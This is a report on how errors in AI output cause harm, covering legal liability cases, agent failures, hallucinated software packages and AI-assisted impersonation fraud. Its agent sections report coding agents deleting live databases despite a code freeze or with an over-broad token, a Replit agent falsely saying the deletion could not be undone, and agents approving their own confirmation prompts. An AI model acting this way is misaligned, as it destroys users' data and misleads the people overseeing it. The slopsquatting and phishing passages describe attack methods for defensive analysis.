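An error is harder to reconstruct when the user is the only witness, as a medical case shows. In August 2025, doctors in Seattle described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who came to hospital believing that a neighbour was poisoning him. To remove chloride from his diet, he had for three months replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online.

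Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He tried to leave, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell whether he had mentioned food or whether the answer had included a warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct for a use other than food. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

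The doctors' test makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it, because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and the same question can get different answers on different days. The case does establish that he acted for three months without asking a doctor or pharmacist, either of whom could have told him that bromide is toxic.

### Who pays when a company's chatbot is wrong?

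The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia that handles small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

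Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so the tribunal knew what the chatbot had said, but it received no evidence of how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the legal reasoning applies either way.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it meant treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is more reliable than another.

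The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it sensibly places the duty to check on the airline, which could correct its chatbot once. Otherwise, every customer would have to verify each answer separately.

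Defamation claims have been harder to win, because the person harmed by a false statement is usually not the one who asked the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the journalist's own doubts. It also found no proof of fault or damage.

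That reasoning gives a company less protection when people believe a false statement than when they check it. In a suit filed in 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview wrongly told them that the state's attorney general was suing it. German law offers a quicker remedy. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact, and treated Grok's posts as the company's own statements.

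Professionals who put their name to work containing a model's errors usually bear the loss, as Deloitte did, and so far they have little prospect of shifting it to the model's developer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled product-liability doctrine for failures in AI legal research. It cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court let claims about the design of an algorithm go forward, as a sign that this may change.

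### How errors pass several readers

In the police, Deloitte and DOGE cases, one person used a model and put the output into an ordinary document without marking it, and the next person received what looked like a colleague's work. Guildford, Rishniw and McDonald all had to deal with the consequences before anyone told them a model was involved. Each document also gained authority as people passed it on. The false claims about Amsterdam went from a search into a commander's letter, then into a formal report that the police drew on for their statements to the media.

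The records show this movement more clearly than they show what people were thinking, but there is some evidence that readers assumed others had checked. The committee accepted that the advisory group would not have wanted to second-guess information from the police. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte. This fits experiments by Le and Kunz, in which people checked less when they were less accountable for monitoring the output.

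Adding reviewers can make a document less reliable if each one checks less carefully because of the others. Suppose three people read a document in turn, and each independently catches 70% of the errors that reach them. Only 2.7% of the errors remain (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each relies on the other two, skims the document and catches just 10%, then 73% remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A single reader who knew that nobody else would check, and who caught 70%, would leave 30%.

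Spot checks do not solve the problem, because the false parts look like the rest. Restrepo and colleagues describe a simulated legal brief in which accurate paragraphs come before an invented case, so a lawyer who checks the opening gains confidence just before the error. Their simulation is highly simplified, uses values they chose themselves, and does not show that real models usually fail in this order. But a spot check can miss an error wherever it falls. Most of Deloitte's references could be sound, and a reader who sampled five might find nothing wrong.

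### The errors that nobody found

All of these cases became known because people with unusual advantages found the errors. The welfare academic knew the literature, Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Talmor was being paid to find weaknesses in the government's case. A reader with such an advantage may never see a false figure in a company's internal forecast. Public bodies are also over-represented, since journalists can request their documents and courts can order them to hand over more.

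The known cases over-represent errors that are easy to prove. As with court citations, an invented source is easier to expose than a real one that does not support the claim, and an author can often defend a reading of a real source. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, a round-up by Bhattacharya (2026) of five cases that embarrassed governments, emphasises invented sources in its title.

When a reviewer catches an invented reference before publication, there is usually no public record, so the known cases also leave out most successful checks. They therefore cannot show how often organisations fail to check, or whether failures are becoming more common. As with court filings, only checks on a random sample of documents would show that.

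## What happens when software acts on model output directly?

Software that acts directly on a model's output can install a program, send a payment or delete a database based on a false statement before anyone has read it. By contrast, in the court filings and official reports, at least one person handled the error and could have stopped it. Software runs only the checks its programmers wrote, and these often test the output's format rather than its truth.

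### How a statement becomes an action

Suppose a company uses a model to process invoices. For each invoice, the model writes a short record with the supplier, the account number and the amount. A second program splits the record into those fields and sends the payment. If the model writes "unclear" where the amount should be, the program stops with an error. But if it writes $12,500 for an invoice of $1,250, the program sends $12,500, because that is a valid amount.

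A coding agent may write a command that a computer runs, or the name of some software to download. In a system with several models, one model's answer becomes part of the next one's input. Any doubt tends to get lost along the way. For example, a colleague might say "I think these files are old copies", but a command to delete the files doesn't include that uncertainty.

In an agent, software acts on model output repeatedly. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action based on that input. A false assumption at one step can therefore affect every later step.

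### How errors add up over long tasks

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an uncorrected error at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 39%. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and numbers of steps.

| Uncorrected errors per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
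|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. Halving the error rate doubles that to 138 steps, so small gains in reliability can make much longer tasks possible.

Real figures differ, partly because errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten but errs at 10% of steps on the tenth, which involves unfamiliar software. Its average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of its 50-step tasks contain an error, not 39%. The tasks that go wrong contain about five errors each.

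A model also becomes more likely to make new mistakes once its earlier ones are in the text it is working from, which makes recovery harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this "self-conditioning". Based on a reading of failed agent runs on three tests, the paper estimates that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern. It acknowledges that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on these tasks.

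Agents can also test and repair their work, so the calculation counts only uncorrected errors. If an agent errs at 5% of steps and its tests catch 80% of those errors, errors remain at 1% of steps, and a 50-step task has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If the tests catch 96%, errors remain at only 0.2% of steps, and the chance falls to about 10%.

Repair works best when the agent has something outside the model to check against, such as a program that either runs or crashes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it without such a check. It also cites findings that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing real software faults, reflected poor tests or answers that had leaked into the training data. The survey treats it as an open question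 whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Invented software packages

Most programs use packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish. Python programmers get them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. An install command downloads whatever package has the given name, and the package's code can then run on the user's computer. If a model invents a package name, the command normally fails unless someone has published a package under that name.

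*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. It had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and from each model's answers about which packages the task or its code required, then checked them against lists from the Python and JavaScript package registries.

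Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. These rates are for models available by early 2024.

Models often repeated the same invented names. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the model repeated the name all ten times, and in 39% it never did. A name produced only once is of little use to an attacker, because only a name that recurs could reach everyone who asks a similar question. An attacker can find recurring names by asking common programming questions, then publish malicious packages under them, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

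Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the names against the live registries in November. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, invented 3.59%, slightly less than any of the newer models. But the gap between commercial and open models had closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2.

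These figures may overstate the risk from current agents, because the five models could not look anything up, and stronger models have come out since. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a paper from August 2026, reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Giving the models retrieved information cut the average rate to 11.5%.

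All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers seem to have done this rarely so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered as real packages within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

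Invented names can also spread from one agent to another. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes "react-codeshift", an invented package name that combines the names of two real packages. It first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of model-written instruction files for coding agents. By January 2026, 237 code repositories contained it, mostly because people had copied the original files.

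Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could. The empty package then got one to four downloads on most days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, but some may have come from people or automated scanners.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by describing it to the agent. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

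Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live records.

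The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not restore databases, and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin later tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack reports that Replit had already documented that rollbacks included database changes, but SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on the subject.

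No human reviewed the deletion before it happened, but Lemkin showed ordinary overreliance when he believed, for a time, the agent's claim that it could not be undone. He told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he "would have challenged that". If he had kept believing the claim, a recoverable loss would have become permanent.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation that may be wrong. The commands the agent ran are better evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database for each published app.

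### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion in 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On April 24, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, working in a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing).

Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the hosting company. The agent found an access token, a string that works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a delete command, which took nine seconds.

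When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If so, it acted directly on a false belief about a storage volume. This explanation deserves the same caution as Replit's, though it is consistent with the agent's task.

The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers arriving whose bookings were missing. Crane believed at the time that the newer backups had been lost with the volume, so Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt other records from payments and emails.

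Tom's Hardware confirms that Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company also kept off-site backups, and that the command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the website did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains, gave access to far more than that job needed.

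Such accidents have continued with newer agents. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on November 4 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after being asked to renumber pages. None of these cases shows how often agents cause serious damage, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

### Models that check other models

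Companies can have a second model check the first model's output, which is quicker and cheaper than having a person review it. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because good models mainly miss questions that have one very tempting wrong option or a mistaken official answer.

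Suppose a company accepts an answer only when two models agree, and each model is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, about 2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Now suppose both models are wrong on 10% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. About 8% of the accepted answers would be wrong. That is lower than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but four times the rate the company might expect.

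Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it made the same mistake. A different kind of grader may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models that only choose between options, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, one of the choice-only models. Adding a second judge helped only a little. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the human raters did not always agree.

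A second model can still help. In Demir's test on court opinions, requiring one of these decision models to agree with Gemini halved the number of wrong citations. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, three of four models could tell real package names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. But however many models agree that a package exists, confirming it requires looking up the name in the registry.

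On long tasks, the software around an agent may shorten or discard the record of earlier steps, which Chen and colleagues note can reduce accuracy. If a summary lists a test as passed when the agent never ran it, a second model that sees only the summary has no evidence that the claim is false.

### Limits on automatic action

Engineers can reduce the damage from a wrong output without making the model more accurate, but each of the usual limits stops only some failures.

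| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check against a trusted list | Invented packages, payments to unknown accounts | The wrong choice among approved items |
| Tests | Faults that someone thought to test for | Other faults, and damage done before the test runs |
| Restricted permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | Mistakes within the job |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss | Harm before the reversal, and errors nobody notices in time |
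| Staged release | An error that reaches every user at once | Harm to the first users, and rare faults |
| Required approval | Costly steps that the approver recognises as wrong | Steps that the approver misunderstands or does not read |

A trusted list has to contain only packages that someone has examined. A list of every package in the registry would block a name that nobody has registered, but would let it through as soon as an attacker registered it. Software can apply a list while the model is still writing, as *PackMonitor* (2026) does to prevent invented names. A list of approved suppliers would not catch the error in the earlier invoice example, because the supplier was right and the amount was wrong. The program would have to compare the amount with the original order.

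Restricted permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A token that worked only for web domains, or only for the staging copy, could not have deleted the live database. An instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. But even tight permissions would not protect a folder of notes that someone asks an agent to edit, since the agent needs access to those notes to do the job.

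Making actions reversible covers that case, as long as the agent cannot also delete the backup. The law professor recovered the files because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident the company applied the same delay to commands sent by software. But some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that discloses private data.

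Staged release means giving a change to a small group first. If a faulty update would cost each of 100,000 customers $10, releasing it to 1% of them limits the loss to $10,000 instead of $1 million, as long as someone notices the fault before the next stage. Staged release doesn't help with a single action like deleting a database, which can't be done in stages.

Approval takes more of people's time than the other limits, so it makes sense to reserve it for high-stakes steps that nobody can undo. Suppose 2 of an agent's 50 steps are of this kind, and each step has a 1% chance of error. The chance that at least one of those two goes wrong is about 2%, and a person has to review two requests instead of 50. The real risk is somewhat higher, because an earlier mistake can carry over into one of the two steps.

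The request also has to reach a person. The tool that installs packages like react-codeshift asks for confirmation first, but Eriksen points out that an agent can answer yes itself. Crane proposes confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a message to the owner's phone. Since people often approve requests without reading them, the message should state the consequence plainly. "Delete the live customer database" gives the owner a better chance of stopping a mistake than a volume's identification number.

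## How is generated content used to impersonate people in authority?

Fraudsters use voice clones, deepfakes and model-written text to pose as someone whose instructions people normally follow, such as a chief executive, a lawyer or a police officer. They then ask for money or access to an account. The false content is deliberate, unlike the football match that Copilot invented, but both mislead people only if nobody checks them.

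### How the fraud works on its victim

A typical fraud against a company begins when an employee receives a message that appears to come from someone they would not want to refuse. The message describes a confidential deal, such as the purchase of another company. The secrecy gives the employee a reason not to mention it to colleagues, who might recognise the fraud, and a deadline gives them a reason to skip the usual steps. Both demands seem plausible because real acquisitions are often secret and urgent.

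A second person then confirms the story, often posing as a lawyer from a well-known firm. The fraudsters control both contacts, but the employee may take the second for verification. A gang that prepares a convincing executive usually prepares a convincing lawyer too, so the lawyer's call is hardly any evidence that the deal is real. Suppose 1 in 20 frauds includes a convincing executive and 1 in 20 includes a convincing lawyer. If the two were independent, only 1 in 400 would include both, and an employee who had heard from both could feel fairly safe. Because gangs usually prepare them together, the true figure is closer to 1 in 20. Steven Schwartz also checked a claim with its own source in the Mata case, when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were genuine.

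Finally, one of the impostors gives the employee an account number for the payment. When impostors want access instead of money, they send the victim a link or ask for a login code.

Generated content can help fraudsters at each stage of an impersonation. A model can write fluent messages in the victim's language, without the mistakes that used to reveal many frauds. A voice clone makes a caller sound like someone the victim knows, and a deepfake makes a person in a video meeting look and sound like them. Forged letters and contracts make the impersonation more convincing, although fraudsters could produce those long before language models existed.

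A deepfake video call can overcome a victim's doubts about an earlier message, as happened in the best-known early case. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts that the employee then joined a video call in which a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed the request. The company lost about $25 million.

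### The Fideuram transfers

In February 2026 fraudsters persuaded Paolo Molesini, the chairman of the private bank Fideuram, to have €95 million sent abroad in three days. Fideuram manages about €450 billion and belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest banking group. The case became public in September, when the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* reported on the investigation. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account and draws on a seizure order from a Milan court.

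On February 23 Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender described the urgent purchase of a foreign bank and said the payments had to go through Fideuram to prevent a leak. Molesini noticed that the number wasn't the one he had for Messina, but the familiar tone and the details reassured him. The amount was also plausible, because payments of this size are normal in such deals.

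Then someone telephoned Molesini, posing as Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman. Nastasi knew nothing about the call. Molesini knew him personally and thought he recognised the voice. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the callers used AI to copy it. That is likely, but a good mimic might have done the same.

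The false lawyer asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement. He also sent a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

The fraudsters also prepared Dario Tramarin, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would make the payments for Molesini. Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive told him on WhatsApp to expect a confidential request from Molesini. When the real Molesini made that request, it seemed to confirm the message. If Tramarin had called Molesini back to check, Molesini would have sincerely confirmed the request. Only a call to Messina, Nastasi or Fideuram's real chief executive, on a number the bank already had, would have exposed the fraud.

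| Date | Transfers | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | 1 | €5.0 million | A Portuguese company |
| February 24 | 6 | €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies |
| February 25 | 4 | €42.6 million | A company with an account in Hong Kong |

On February 25 the Portuguese bank BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Fideuram recovered all of the Hong Kong payments, which were made that same day. Of the €52.6 million sent to Portuguese companies on the previous two days, the authorities blocked only €13.1 million. The rest moved quickly through other accounts and into cryptocurrency.

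Reports differ on how much is still missing. Reuters and Il Post give €36 million, and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) gives "at least" that much. Williams and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* give about €39.5 million. The higher figure is more convincing because it is what remains after subtracting the €42.6 million from Hong Kong and the €13.1 million in Portugal from the total. Reuters' figures are inconsistent, since €95 million less the €53 million it lists as recovered leaves €42 million, not €36 million. La Stampa also reports that similar frauds hit Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank.

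Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. According to Reuters' sources, prosecutors are investigating a foreign national on suspicion of computer fraud and are not investigating Molesini or any other Fideuram executive.

### The New York indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a series of frauds that followed almost the same pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September. The United States has asked for their extradition. The department uses "super intelligence" here for what news reports call AI.

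No court has yet tested the charges. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny them.

According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment describes emails to companies' accounting departments that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The group behind the emails allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes their image, in telephone or video calls. The supposed executive allegedly told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, and a member of the group played the lawyer and gave the payment instructions. Prosecutors allege that the frauds ran from July 2024 to February 2026.

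Prosecutors say Soall mainly posed as British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the script included language to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Hazan and Sheetrit are accused of laundering the money.

The alleged total is about $129 million, though the department's announcement also uses the phrase "more than $100 million". ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the six losses that prosecutors itemised:

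| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total, so the public knows little about most of the victims. If the others lost similar amounts, there would be about 24 victims. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies. Even if it targeted only 2,000, roughly 1 in 80 paid. The true number of victims could be quite different, but this kind of fraud can evidently fail nearly every time and still be very profitable.

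The announcement does not name the tools the group allegedly used or explain how the imitation worked. A trial may show whether the voices were good copies and whether the employees had ever heard the executives speak.

### Posing as officials

Fraudsters also pose as public officials, sometimes to get into accounts rather than to steal money. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The senders tried to build rapport and then get into the targets' personal accounts, for example by sending a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. Fraudsters who take over an account can then impersonate its owner to the owner's contacts.

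In the summer of 2025, *The Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

Earlier in 2025, fraudsters in Italy similarly used a generated voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business owners for money to free journalists supposedly held in the Middle East, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. The story of a secret ransom made it plausible that a minister would call a private citizen, and gave that citizen a reason not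 to check with the ministry.

Ordinary people are targets as well. In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in what police described as the cloned voice of Steve Moser, from the county sheriff's office. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon, so Moser is probably one of Blackmon's officers. The callers also used Moser's photograph. In such frauds, the caller claims that the victim has missed jury duty or faces an arrest warrant. Cole notes that reports of similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania that month did not explicitly mention cloned voices.

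The FBI issued another warning shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, similar to one it had issued in 2024. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that scammers "could exploit" the elections by using AI-made voices, images and messages to pose as candidates, campaigns and government bodies. The schemes included fake requests for donations, an "investment pool" that would pay out if a candidate won, and messages telling people they were not registered to vote, with a link to a fake registration page. The quoted parts of the warning do not give the number of these frauds that used AI.

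### What the FBI's figures count

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It also received 32,424 complaints about people impersonating the government, with losses of $798 million, or about $25,000 per complaint.

The AI figure may be an undercount because it depends on victims knowing or suspecting that the fraudsters used AI. Someone who pays after hearing a convincing voice clone may never learn that it was a clone, and well-written text contains no reliable sign that a model wrote it. Many victims also never report the crime because they are embarrassed or see no chance of getting their money back. But the figure may also include complaints that have little to do with generated content. A victim of a fraudulent investment scheme might mention AI only because the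 seller promised that AI would pick the shares.

The government-impersonation figure, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers everyone who posed as an official such as a tax inspector or police officer, including those who simply telephoned and lied. The two figures also overlap, because a complaint about a cloned sheriff's voice could count towards both. Adding them to get $1.7 billion would therefore count some losses twice and include many frauds that involved no AI.

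The FBI's report for 2024 lists 17,367 complaints of government impersonation and $406 million in losses, both nearly double the previous year's figures. AI may have contributed, but the totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI rather than from more callers or more victims reporting the crime.

### Can people hear a cloned voice?

People are not good at recognising cloned voices, even when they know that some of the voices they hear are fake. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants judged that a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate test, participants judged whether individual voices were real or generated, and correctly identified the generated ones about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

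A 60% detection rate is almost useless in an office. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is fake, and that an employee correctly identifies 60% of fake voices and 60% of real ones. Over 1,000 calls, the employee would have a 60% chance of catching the fake but would also suspect about 400 genuine callers. After that many false alarms, anyone would soon stop reporting their suspicions.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, compared with 62% of real voices. A listener's belief that a voice is human is therefore very weak evidence that it is. The figure was lower, at 41%, for voices that software generated without copying a particular person.

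Listeners did better in an earlier experiment. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to English or Mandarin speech and detected the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. Better software may explain the drop from 73% to about 60%, but the studies used different speakers and methods, so they do not establish a trend.

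Fake video does not seem much easier to detect than fake audio. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found average accuracy of 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The uncertainty was large enough that none of these was clearly better than guessing.

Unlike these participants, a fraud victim can ask the caller a question that only the real person could answer. The victim may also know the voice well, whereas many experiments use strangers' voices. But participants know to listen for fakes, while an accountant answering the telephone usually isn't thinking about them. Molesini knew Nastasi and still mistook the caller for him. Recognising a voice may even do harm if it makes listeners feel that they have already checked who is calling.

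### Phishing written by models

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Researchers can directly measure how often phishing works by sending harmless imitations and counting the clicks.

In 2023 IBM's security researchers tested two phishing emails on employees of a healthcare company, one written with ChatGPT and the other by their own specialists. The specialists' email got clicks from 14% of recipients, compared with 11% for the ChatGPT email. But it took about 16 hours to write, while the ChatGPT email took five minutes and a few instructions.

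*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that phishing emails written by a language model got as many clicks as those written by human experts. Each of the 101 participants received one of four kinds of email. Generic phishing messages got clicks from 12% of recipients. Messages tailored to the recipient got clicks from 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when a model did the research and writing by itself, and 56% when a model wrote them with some human help. The model's research on the recipient was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

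The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it cannot show that the model and the experts were equally good. It does show that tailored messages worked much better than generic ones and that a model could do the tailoring. Both experiments used older models, and current ones would probably write at least as well.

Click rates vary greatly with the message and the audience. In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than sending $5 million, so these rates don't show how often a fraud like the one at Fideuram would succeed.

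### How much does AI add?

Nearly every part of these frauds is older than voice cloning. *The Economic Times* reported in 2019 that fraudsters had taken $18.6 million from the Indian subsidiary of the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, using emails in the chief executive's name and a series of conference calls about a secret acquisition. People on the calls played the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer, apparently without any AI. *Il Giornale* compares the Fideuram case with this earlier fraud and considers the cloned voice a leap forward, although the two cases are remarkably similar.

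The Crosetto fraud also has a close predecessor. In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters posed as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked rich people for money to ransom hostages. In video calls, one of them wore a silicone mask and sat in an imitation of the minister's office. They collected more than €50 million, far more than Moratti lost.

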